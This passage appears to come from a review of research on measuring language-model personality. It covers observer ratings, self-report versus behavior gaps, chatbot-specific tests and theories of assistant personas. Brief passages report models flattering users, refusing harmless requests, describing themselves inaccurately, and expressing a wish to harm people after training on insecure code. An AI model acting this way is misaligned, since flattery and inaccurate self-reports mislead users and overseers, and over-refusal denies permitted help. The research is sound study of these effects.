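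The situation also has to let the trait show. In *AVI-Personality* (2026), people answered interview questions on video, and observers rated them. For most traits, the observers' ratings matched self-ratings better when the questions were designed to bring out that trait. Connelly and Ones found that strangers agreed least when they had only a text or an online chat to judge from, which is all most chatbot users have.

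### Seven models and 70 people

In November 2026, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff published a study in *Scientific Reports* that tested models and people with the same procedure. *Chatbots with personality?*, from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, summarizes the study. Seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Llama-3 and Gemini 2.5, described themselves in German ten times each, and 70 people did so once each. All filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and self-esteem, then answered open-ended questions about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Ten people and six chatbots rated their 140 texts.

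On the self-report questionnaires, the models scored higher than the people in conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The human raters also scored the models' texts higher than the human texts on every trait in the study, with the largest difference in emotional stability. On some traits, including openness and self-esteem, the chatbot raters tended to give human authors higher scores than the human raters did.

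The human raters confirmed the models' flattering profile, but they based their ratings on the models' own claims. If a model writes that it stays calm under stress, readers will probably rate it high on emotional stability. These ratings are closer to a second self-report than to an observation of behavior. High scores on every trait could also come from a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises ratings of unrelated qualities.

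### What users notice in a chatbot

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 500 GPT-4o chatbots different personalities and had each one fill in a personality questionnaire. Then 500 people chatted with them, for eight or nine turns each, and rated the personality they perceived. The chatbots' self-reports correlated with these ratings at .58 for agreeableness and at only .20 to .33 for the other four traits. Zou and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt self-report questionnaires as a way to check a chatbot's design.

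For comparison, the researchers cite an average correlation of .36 between people's self-ratings and ratings by informants. Most of the chatbots' correlations are slightly lower, though their users knew them only from a short text conversation. But the researchers had assigned the chatbots' personalities, which makes high correlations easier to get.

With about one user per chatbot, some of the mismatch must also come from the users. If a rating has a reliability of *r*, even a perfect self-report can correlate with it at no more than √*r*. Two strangers' ratings of the same person typically correlate at about .30, which would put the limit at √.30 = .55. By the same reasoning, a correlation of .30 with a single user would rise to .30 / .55 = .55 if researchers averaged the ratings of very many users. These human figures may not apply to chatbots, but a low correlation with one rater doesn't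 prove that the self-report is wrong.

Agreeableness had the highest correlation here, although it is one of the harder traits for strangers to judge in people. A disagreeable person may hide it from a stranger, but a chatbot instructed to be disagreeable has no reason to, and rudeness is easy to see in text.

### Several observers for each model

The obvious remedy for unreliable raters is to use more of them. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, did this with simulated acquaintances:

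1. They created 100 characters for GPT-4o to play, each with a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. Adjectives such as "timid" and "silent" described the levels.
2. Each character got 15 observers, also played by GPT-4o: five friends, five relatives and five people from work.
3. Each observer had conversations with the character in five everyday scenarios, such as a mentor asking for advice about a project.
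4. The character rated itself on a 50-item IPIP questionnaire, and each observer rated the character on the same items after rereading their conversations. The researchers averaged the 15 observers' ratings.

In a small check, 16 people each read five of the conversations and rated the character. The table gives rank correlations:

| Trait | Assigned level and self-report | Assigned level and observers | Human raters and self-report | Human raters and observers |
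|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |

The self-reports matched the assigned levels almost perfectly, but the adjectives were still in the prompt when the model filled in the questionnaire. The observers never saw the adjectives, so the high correlations for their ratings on four traits show that the assigned personality came through in conversation. Openness was the exception, as expected for a trait that is mostly about thoughts. Neuroticism is also hard to see in people, but a model playing an anxious character may state its worries openly.

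Huang and Hadfi conclude that observers agree better with human judgment than self-reports do. The correlations support this only weakly, because with 16 ratings a correlation must reach about .50 to be statistically significant, and the observers' correlations for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism do not. The distances between scores give more consistent support. The observers' scores were closer than the self-reports to the human raters' scores on all five traits, and the same was true when the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. For GPT-4o's agreeableness, the average gap was 0.47 points for observers and 1.19 for self-reports. Some of this advantage may come from self-reports being extreme, since cautious raters who stay near the middle of the scale will be closer to each other than to an extreme score.

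Observers also rated the characters 0.91 points more agreeable than the characters rated themselves, a much larger gap than psychologists find between people's self-ratings and ratings by those close to them. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training models to please users biases their self-reports, but the training may have affected the conversations instead. GPT-4o was told to play one character, Ethan, with the lowest possible level of agreeableness. Ethan rated himself 1.7, while his observers rated him 3.0. In a conversation with his mentor, he was unadventurous and unsure of himself, but he apologized for not being more helpful. GPT-4o seems to have described the assigned disagreeable character in its self-ratings but played a milder one in conversation.

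### Inferring traits from open-ended text

Observers can also judge traits without a conversation. *LMLPA* (2024), short for Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment, has a model answer in its own words and then infers trait scores from the text. This avoids answer options, whose order and labels can change a score. Its developers call the result a "linguistic personality", a suitably limited term for traits that appear in writing.

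Researchers have tested this kind of inference more thoroughly on people, because they can compare the result with a questionnaire. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model interviewed people and estimated their Big Five scores. Its estimates correlated at .38 to .58 with the people's scores on a 50-item IPIP questionnaire. Earlier studies, which mostly used existing texts such as Facebook posts, had found correlations of .25 to .40. The new correlations may be higher because the model could ask follow-up questions when an answer was unclear. The highest, .58, accounts for only about a third of the variation in scores.

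Observers who judge people's traits accurately from their writing may not do as well with models. Someone who writes cheerfully about friends usually has friends, but a model may write the same sentences because its training favored a warm tone. Chatbots' style may also hide individual differences. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar but losing the identity* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inferred people's traits less accurately from their writing after a language model had edited it.

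### Length, polish and knowing that the author is an AI

Small changes in style can change how people see a chatbot. In *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024) added simple sociable cues to short messages in an online experiment with 168 participants. The cues clearly affected how participants perceived the chatbot on most of the Big Five traits, and how warm and humanlike it seemed.

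Length and polish are particularly hard to separate from personality. A long, carefully organized answer may look conscientious even if the model writes that way about everything. In Körner and colleagues' study, people said the length of the models' texts and their stilted, technical language were signs that an AI had written them. They identified the author correctly 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the chatbot raters. Many of their personality ratings may therefore partly reflect what they expect of an AI. In *PersonaLLM*, by Jiang, Zhang and Cao (2023), readers judged some assigned traits with up to 80% accuracy, but were less accurate when they knew an AI had written the text. Researchers could reduce these effects by giving raters texts of similar length and not naming the author, although many raters would still guess who wrote them.

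### One conversation is a small sample

Most observers see a chatbot in only one kind of situation. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, models with identical personality prompts differed in wording and emotional tone across tasks. A user who has only negotiated with a chatbot may find it much colder than a user who has asked it for comfort would. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) also treat expressed personality as a product of both the assigned traits and the situation. They used two models as judges and interpreted the scores as perceived expression, not as a model's true personality.

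Connelly and Ones report that people's judgments of one another improve with closeness, such as being a friend or spouse, but hardly at all with the amount of contact alone. Lengthening a conversation with a chatbot may therefore not help much, and varying the task would probably be more useful. In Huang and Hadfi's study, ratings differed with the observer's relationship to the character. Observers from work gave higher scores for conscientiousness than friends and relatives did, and relatives gave higher scores for agreeableness than observers from work.

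### Models as judges

Model judges are cheap, and their ratings can agree closely with people's. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) had ChatGPT-4 rate the personalities of 226 public figures and compared its ratings with the average ratings given by 600 people. The correlations were .76 to .87, depending on the trait. But ChatGPT-4's training data probably included a lot about what people think of these figures, so it could repeat their reputations without judging any behavior.

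Judges can also agree because they like the same people. *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) predicted people's ratings of public figures' personalities from GPT-3's representations of their names. The predictions correlated with the ratings at .78 to .88, but the correlations fell to .53 to .70 when the researchers controlled for the figures' likability and demographics.

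When a model rates another model, the two may share biases. A judge that has learned to treat polite, balanced answers as normal may not rate such an answer as unusually agreeable. The risk is greatest in designs like Huang and Hadfi's, where GPT-4o played both the characters and all 15 observers. Giving the observers different names, ages and relationships did not make their judgments independent. Körner and colleagues used six chatbots as raters, but at least two, Gemma and Gemini, came from the same families as models that had written some of the texts.

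### What agreement between observers establishes

If observers agree, they have noticed something in common, and their average is more dependable than a single opinion. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how quickly this improves. If two single raters correlate at *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If individual observers' ratings correlate at *r* = .30, the average rating from five observers has a reliability of .68. Reliability rises to .75 with seven observers and .87 with 15. Huang and Hadfi similarly found little benefit from using more than five to seven observers.

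However, averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. Suppose each rating is the sum of three independent parts: the trait, an impression that all raters share (such as a reaction to polish), and the rater's own error. Their variances across models are *T*, *S* and *E*. Two raters then correlate at (*T* + *S*) / (*T* + *S* + *E*), while one rater's scores correlate with the trait at √(*T* / (*T* + *S* + *E*)). If *T* is 0.2, *S* is 0.6 and *E* is 0.2, the raters agree at .80, but each correlates with the trait at only .45. Averaging the ratings of an unlimited number of raters would raise that correlation only to .50.

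The shared impression can be an accurate picture of chatbots in general. People also judge one another partly by what people are generally like. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* found that raters' views of a stranger followed the profile of the average person much more closely (a coefficient of .64) than what was distinctive about that stranger (.12). Blandfort and Pawar found a similar pattern in models' predictions of behavior. On a test of discrimination, smaller models' self-reports correlated at .74 with one another but at only .35 with their own behavior. When six models were asked about one another by name, they predicted their own behavior (.16) about as well as that of the others (.15). Every other model predicted Llama-3.3's behavior better than Llama-3.3 did.

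Agreement between observers is stronger evidence when they have seen different conversations. They can't all be reacting to the same text, so the model must have behaved somewhat consistently, and they must have interpreted its behavior in similar ways. Huang and Hadfi's observers did see different conversations, but the character's prompt contained the same personality description every time, which could explain the consistency. Repeating the experiment without assigned personalities, and with both people and models from several developers as observers, would show whether a model's default character is also recognizable across settings. Connelly and Ones also require ratings to predict relevant behavior, which a shared but mistaken impression would not do.

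## Tests designed for AI systems

Human personality inventories have items about parties, chores and moods, but none about the habits people notice in chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, flattering the user or writing far more than needed. If models differ mainly in these habits, Big Five scores may fail to predict their behavior because the inventories measure the wrong traits. Serapio-García's team reported some of the best evidence for using human inventories on models, but in comments published by Gates Cambridge, a scholarship program at the University of Cambridge, Serapio-García also warned against "blindly trusting survey instruments" made for human characteristics.

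### A questionnaire about chatbot habits

Juan Manuel Contreras tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026). Contreras started from 12 tendencies that earlier research had found to vary between models, including hedging, apologizing, agreeing too readily and dwelling on the worst case. Each tendency got 20 statements and five scenarios, for a total of 300 items. The statements were rated from 1 to 5, and about half were reverse-keyed. Each scenario had four possible responses.

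The items follow wording rules meant for AI respondents. They describe habits rather than feelings and leave out words like "always", which lead every model to give the same answer. They also don't ask for confessions. Models uniformly deny doing anything "unnecessarily", so an item about refusals reads "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable."

In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, in a fresh conversation every time. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as smaller and open models. Contreras ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements and kept the 100 that clearly belonged to one of five factors:

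| Factor | Statements | What a high scorer claims to do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user, structures answers, engages with the request |
| Deference | 26 | Stays within the request and withholds judgment |
| Guardedness | 16 | Acts cautiously and refuses ambiguous requests |
| Boldness | 10 | Gives original, confident and opinionated answers |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help |

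Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for every factor. The same factors appeared in both halves of the 30 runs, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so this shows only that the answers are repeatable. As a harder test, Contreras left out each developer's models in turn. At least 90% of the statements stayed with their original factor, although the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

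The number of factors is less certain. The rule Contreras chose in advance gave 19, most of them small, but Contreras settled on five after comparing solutions with five to nine. Even a lenient five-factor model fit the answers poorly, with a CFI of .65. The five factors usefully summarize how these models describe themselves, but another set of models might produce a different list.

### Comparing the answers with behavior

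To see whether the self-descriptions were accurate, Contreras gave the models 20 casual requests that let them show a trait but did not force them to. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which a bold model might answer with strong opinions. Each model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on the five factors. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the answers except those from their own companies' models.

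The table gives the correlations across the 25 models:

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Human and model judges agreed fairly well, so the models did differ in ways that others could see, but the models' self-descriptions hardly reflected those differences. The average correlation for the models was .09, with a 95% confidence interval that had an upper limit of .18, whereas people's self-ratings correlate with informants' ratings at about .36.

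Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this. Because of that noise, even a perfect self-report could have correlated with the ratings at most .55 to .78, depending on the factor. Correcting for it raises the correlation for verbosity from .40 to .71, but the correlations for the other four factors stay between −.18 and .26.

Models' self-descriptions failed most clearly on guardedness, the factor people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself two standard deviations below average, while people placed it slightly above. Contreras suggests that post-training may teach models to call themselves careful regardless of how cautious they are, but Claude's low self-rating doesn't fit this explanation well.

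Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 has a confidence interval from −.18 to .70, so it could be due to chance. Models with higher self-reported verbosity didn't write noticeably longer answers (a correlation of .12 with word count), but they tended to offer further help more often (.35). This fits the verbosity statements, which are largely about unrequested extras.

### What the new items settle

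The new items in Contreras describe things that chatbots do every day, but the models' answers were still a poor guide to which models do them most. Contreras concludes that the earlier failures of self-report can't be explained entirely by models knowing their own habits but being unable to express them in answers about parties and chores. Contreras does not claim that the new items predict behavior better than items written for humans.

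Other explanations remain possible. A model may respond consistently to rating scales and consistently to casual requests, but differently between the two. Twenty requests may also be too few to reveal a model's habits.

The small number of models also limits the conclusions. The interval for boldness runs from −.33 to .47, so the true correlation could be zero or as high as the one between people's self-ratings and informants' ratings. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of .40. Models from the same company also share training data and methods, so these 25 models provide less information than 25 unrelated ones would. The evidence is therefore stronger for the low average than for the result on any single factor.

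### Human traits in realistic situations

Other researchers have written new questions to measure traits taken from human tests. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduced TRAIT, a test of 8,000 questions expanded from the BFI and the Short Dark Triad using ATOMIC-10X, a large database of common-sense knowledge about everyday events. Each trait has about 1,000 questions instead of the eight to ten in the original questionnaires, so one odd question affects the result much less.

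In TRAIT, a model chooses between actions instead of giving a rating, so a preference for high numbers can't affect its score, though a preference for a certain option letter still could. According to Contreras, TRAIT's developers reported better reliability for language models.

The new format can also change the result. Contreras cites a case in which Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the BFI and 5 out of 5 on a situation meant to show the same trait. After post-training, openness scores fell on TRAIT but rose on the BFI.

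The 300 new items allow a more direct comparison because they include both statements and scenarios about the same 12 tendencies. The 25 models' rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on the scenarios, with an average correlation of −.07. Five scenarios per tendency may be too few for a precise score, but we would expect at least some agreement if both formats measured the same trait. A ranking based on either format may therefore depend as much on the format as on the models.

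The answers a model chooses from a list also may not match how it behaves in conversation. For example, a model that picks the patient response may not write one to a rude user. The situational judgment study by Taubenfeld and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by letting models reply in their own words.

### Comparing pairs of answers

If models describe themselves inaccurately, researchers can study the models' answers to ordinary prompts instead. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit for this. It defines a personality trait as any characteristic that distinguishes a model's answers from those of other models and isn't usually considered a capability. This is much broader than the psychological definition and includes frequent use of emojis or bold text. The traits come from published studies, online discussions of how models differ, and programs that search pairs of answers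 for differences.

The method uses two answers to the same request. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides which answer shows more of a trait, such as which is friendlier. This is easier than giving each answer a friendliness score that stays consistent over thousands of requests. The researchers then compare the judge's choices with another set of choices, such as which answer users preferred:

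strength = *κ* × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait. Cohen's kappa, *κ*, measures agreement beyond chance. The toolkit sets chance agreement at one half for this calculation, so *κ* is twice the observed agreement minus 1. Strength is relevance times *κ*. Suppose one answer is clearly more verbose in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and users prefer that answer in 480 of the 800. Relevance is .8, observed agreement is .6, *κ* is .2, and strength is .16. Strength can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that users tend to prefer the answer with less of the trait.

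To describe a model, the researchers replace the users' choices with a rule that always picks that model's answer. A positive strength then means that the model shows the trait more than the models it was compared with. This is useful for finding differences, but it can miss a problem that all the models share. If they all flatter users equally, flattery will have a strength of about zero for each of them.

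The researchers also used the toolkit to find out which traits people reward. They analyzed 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' choices between answers:

| The preferred answer tended to… | Strength |
|---|---|
| have more structured formatting | .17 |
| be more verbose | .16 |
| be more factually correct | .11 |
| make more confident statements | .10 |
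| acknowledge limits or uncertainty more | −.05 |
| refuse to answer | −.05 |
| have a more avoidant tone | −.07 |
| be more concise | −.09 |

These effects are modest, but training a model on such choices could still make it wordier and more confident. Preferences also depend on the task. Verbosity had a strength of .20 for songwriting and −.03 for professional emails, so a single verbosity score can't show whether a model writes too much.

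### Judges and private benchmarks

A judge can also assess each model's answers to prompts chosen to reveal certain habits. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this approach on 18 models. The leading models had become similar in abstract and causal reasoning, but sycophancy varied greatly across models. This supports the case for new dimensions, since a Big Five profile has no separate score for sycophancy.

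The same study also assigned the models Myers-Briggs types, which clustered around ISTJ and ESTJ. AI Psychometrics Lab had most often obtained INTJ from models' self-reports. The two studies used different models and methods, so their results don't show which type is more accurate, but the disagreement is another reason not to treat a type as a fixed property of chatbots.

Commercial testers have also started to measure personality. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes AA-PersonalityBench in its *AI Model Evaluations*. This benchmark covers how models communicate, not whether they are correct. It has 30 judged personality traits, which the company combines into eight indexes, and 21 measured communication characteristics.

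An index makes models easier to compare, but two models could get the same index score with opposite strengths on the traits that make it up. AA-PersonalityBench also uses a private dataset, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but harder for outsiders to check whether the prompts bring out the intended traits.

### Who chooses the traits and who scores them

None of these tests avoids human choices about what to measure:

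| Test | Source of the traits | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Contreras' questionnaire | Factor analysis of statements about known chatbot habits | The model's ratings of itself |
| TRAIT | The Big Five and the Dark Triad | The model's choice between actions |
| *Feedback Forensics* | A list compiled by researchers | A model judge's choice between two answers |
| AA-PersonalityBench | A list of 30 traits and 21 characteristics | Judgments and direct measurements |

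Factor analysis can show which habits go together, but it can't detect a habit that no test item covers. A compiled list has the same limit, and it may also count one tendency several times under different names.

Researchers have checked the scoring methods in different ways. Contreras compared self-reports with independent ratings of behavior, and four of the five factors failed this check. *Feedback Forensics* compared model judges with human annotators before choosing Gemini 2.5 Flash. This comparison tests whether the judge can recognize a trait in an answer, which is necessary but doesn't show that a model will display the trait in other settings.

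Model judges also rate traits somewhat differently from people. In Contreras' study, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people's ratings. People seem to have distinguished long answers from needlessly long ones more than the judges did. *Feedback Forensics* reports that, on another set of 10,000 conversations, GPT-4 Turbo favored verbose answers with a strength of .38, compared with .30 and .32 for two sets of expert choices. The researchers suggest that model judges may follow simpler rules than people.

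Models may share an idea of what makes a good assistant, which could bias both their self-reports and the ratings they give as judges. Models' own ratings of their responsiveness correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the correlation with the judges. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant, and Contreras did not correct for testing several factors, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, a researcher who checked self-reports only against model judges would conclude that the questionnaire worked. Contreras therefore recommends checking model judges of abstract traits against human ratings, because agreement among several model judges can't reveal a bias they all share.

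## Whether a language model can have a personality

Questions about chatbot habits suit a model better than questions about parties, but using them still assumes that the model has lasting tendencies to measure. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Gregory Serapio-García calls whether language models have a personality at all "a loaded question". Some researchers reject human trait terms for models, while others treat personality as a property of the text a model writes. A third group attributes it to a character the model plays, and a fourth looks for tendencies that persist across roles.

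### Six criteria for a trait

The most systematic case against human trait terms comes from Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, published in March, four months before their study of 244 models. They take six characteristics of traits from personality psychology and conclude that models fully meet none of them:

| Criterion | Why models fall short, according to Zierahn and colleagues |
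|---|---|
| Internal cause | Answers may only reflect which words go together in the training data |
| Stability over time | There are few studies, and their results conflict |
| Consistency across situations | Scores change with the prompt, the assigned personality and the conversation partner |
| Differences between individuals | Most models share the same desirable profile |
| Relevance to behavior | Scores predict behavior in some studies but not in others |
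| Apt description | Items such as "I leave my belongings around" don't apply to a model |

Several of these failures are not decisive. The evidence for internal causes is stronger than the paper suggests. Persona vectors, which the paper does not discuss, show that models contain something that can cause trait-like behavior, though they do not show that a model has a lasting level of the trait without an added vector.

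Zierahn and colleagues mainly show that evidence about stability is missing. People would not fully meet the stability criterion either, since their traits are only moderately consistent over long periods, according to *How Stable, Really?*.

If models didn't differ from each other, ranking them would be pointless, but they could still have tendencies. A friendly person who moves to a village where everyone is equally friendly is still friendly. Similarly, if the Big Five describe models badly, other traits might still describe them well.

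Consistency and relevance to behavior matter more. A tendency that disappears when a researcher rewords the question, and that predicts nothing else, is not a trait. But researchers can apply these criteria only after deciding which changes to the prompt count as a new situation for the same character and which produce a different one.

Zierahn and colleagues argue that the tests don't measure anything equivalent to human personality, but they don't claim that models have no stable characteristics. They suggest looking for characteristics such as how strictly a model follows instructions or how readily it adapts.

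### Personality as a property of text

Serapio-García and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by calling the personality of models "synthetic" and saying they measure it in the models' outputs under specific prompts. A reader can similarly judge how anxious a letter sounds without knowing whether its author felt anxious.

Researchers can test this position without settling whether a model has an inner life, by checking whether two questionnaires agree about the text. But the score describes only a particular set of texts, and researchers choose the prompts that produce them. With a different set of fifty character descriptions, GPT-4o might have had a different average.

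The paper also goes beyond this limited claim by describing psychological testing as a way to quantify "latent traits in LLMs" that might predict behavior in other tasks. A latent trait is an unobserved cause of what someone says and does. For a model's answers to predict its behavior elsewhere, the answers and the behavior must share a cause outside the text, so the first of the six criteria applies again.

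### A model that plays characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as an improvising actor. Its example is the game of 20 questions, in which a person would think of an object and stick to it. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without choosing an object in advance. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

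In their view, a model handles characters the same way. At any point, many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. None is the model's true self, because it is "role-play all the way down". If so, a model would have no fixed level of extraversion before the first item of a questionnaire, and its early answers would help determine the later ones.

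Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models. A chatbot that gives nearly the same answers in every new conversation doesn't seem to be drawing freely from many characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this consistency arises because post-training refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, traits belong to the Assistant rather than the network, as jealousy belongs to Othello rather than Shakespeare.

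The best evidence for this view comes from how training on one task affects a model's behavior on others. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request is just following instructions. The models seem to have learned what kind of character would write such code.

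Chatbots also make mistakes that fit a human character better than a computer program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why people crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a blazer and a tie.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it could be like an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play.

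One of their experiments suggests that preferences also affect text outside the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. Asked to complete the user's message rather than reply to it, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 variants of the experiment, it generally favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Post-training may have given the network a preference of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may have spread to text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

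A trait that belongs to a character may still be real. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters plausibly have real mental states, because attributing beliefs and desires to them predicts a conversation better than a lower-level description does. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) suggests testing whether a model's expressions of emotion are role play by comparing what happens inside the model when a user asks it to play a sad character with what happens when it expresses sadness unprompted. The same comparison would work for agreeableness. If the two patterns of internal activity were very similar, the model's usual agreeableness might also be a role, although a model might use the same mechanisms for both either way.

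### Tendencies that show through every role

If a model has tendencies of its own, they should remain when it plays someone else. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* with 40 stories and six models. They stopped each story partway through and had one model play all the main characters from there. At 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences, they also removed the character's personality, motivations and relationships from the prompt, leaving only facts such as the character's name, location and memories. Another model rated how forceful each choice was on a five-level scale. The lowest level was giving way, and the highest was crossing a line, for example by using threats or theft.

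When interviewed during the stories, the characters still answered in keeping with their descriptions, with average scores of 87 to 96 out of 100. But the stories became calmer than the originals and left their conflicts unresolved. Only seven of the 240 new versions ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill.

This is partly because, in about three out of four cases, the model's choice without the persona was already one that the persona would accept. The persona demonstrably changed how forceful the choice was in fewer than one case in five. Where the model and the persona disagreed, the model was usually more cautious. The personas still had some influence over extreme actions. When a persona called for one, five of the six models followed it about four times out of five.

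This is good evidence of a shared tendency towards caution, which none of the Big Five traits describes well. It is weaker evidence that the caution belongs to the network rather than the Assistant. As Zhang and colleagues note, removing the persona shows the default behavior of a post-trained assistant. The characters may all seem cautious because the network itself has that tendency, or because training it to play a cautious Assistant has affected how it plays every other character. Giving the same stories to base models would help distinguish these explanations. It would also help to know what ordinary people would do in the characters' place, since authors tend to choose dramatic actions over sensible ones.

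### What would have the trait

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several things a mind in a language model could be, including the model itself, the hardware, a single conversation and a persona. The hardware is the easiest to rule out, for personality as well as for minds, because one server can process many conversations at once and successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in different states.

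Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to something tied to a conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model as what users talk to because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. These are weaker reasons for denying that the model has a personality. Something that doesn't change is a good candidate for having a lasting tendency, which could be a tendency to respond differently to different contexts.

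The choice determines which scores should agree. Suppose a model scores 4.5 on agreeableness at the start of an ordinary conversation and 3.0 after a long exchange with a distressed user. It scores 1.5 in a separate conversation where it is prompted to play a villain.

| What has the trait | Which scores should agree | What the example shows |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | All three | A large inconsistency |
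| The default assistant | 4.5 and 3.0, if the assistant is still the active character | A moderate inconsistency, or a change of character |
| The prompted villain | 1.5 and later scores with the same prompt | Nothing yet, because there is only one score |
| One conversation | 4.5 and 3.0 | A change during the conversation |

Studies that count every score change caused by a persona prompt as evidence of instability are testing the model's weights rather than the default assistant. A study of the default assistant should leave those prompts out, but it still has to explain why reversing the order of the answer options changes a score.

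Some evidence suggests that the default assistant and a prompted persona are different kinds of thing. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not. In another experiment, researchers found an internal pattern that tracks how much a model likes a task. This pattern responded weakly to writing a phishing email in the default assistant, but strongly when the model had an "evil" persona. The preference changed with the persona, which supports the view that preferences belong to characters.

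Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona lasts through a conversation. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as a conscious being, and edited the stored internal activity from its earlier replies to be closer to that of the usual assistant. They left the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. So the persona depended at least partly on the stored activity, and not only on the words. The researchers call the result preliminary, and it comes from one model and one conversation.

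On one view that Beckmann and Butlin consider, a conversation contains a new individual whenever the persona changes. If any large change in a trait means that a new individual has appeared, no individual can ever be inconsistent, and personality is stable by definition. They also discuss Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. He is usually considered the same man with a different personality, although people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". To avoid the circularity, researchers would have to identify a persona by something other than its trait scores, such as a distinct region of the model's internal activity. So far there is only partial evidence that such regions have clear boundaries.

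Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, doubts that there is one right answer to what a chatbot's "I" refers to. When a chatbot says that a conversation will help it improve, "I" must refer to something beyond that conversation, because any improvement would come from later training. When it denies having said something in another window, "I" refers only to the current conversation. Shanahan concludes that people can move between these meanings, and that none of the candidates is an enduring self. Researchers measuring personality have less freedom to do this, because the scores they compare must belong to the same thing.

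### The debate about people and situations

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. After Mischel's criticism in 1968, they argued for more than two decades about whether behavior depends more on the person or on the situation, and according to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, the argument has not fully ended. In 2004, William Fleeson argued in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that both sides were right. Traits predict behavior poorly at any single moment, but behavior over long periods is highly stable, and traits predict it very well.

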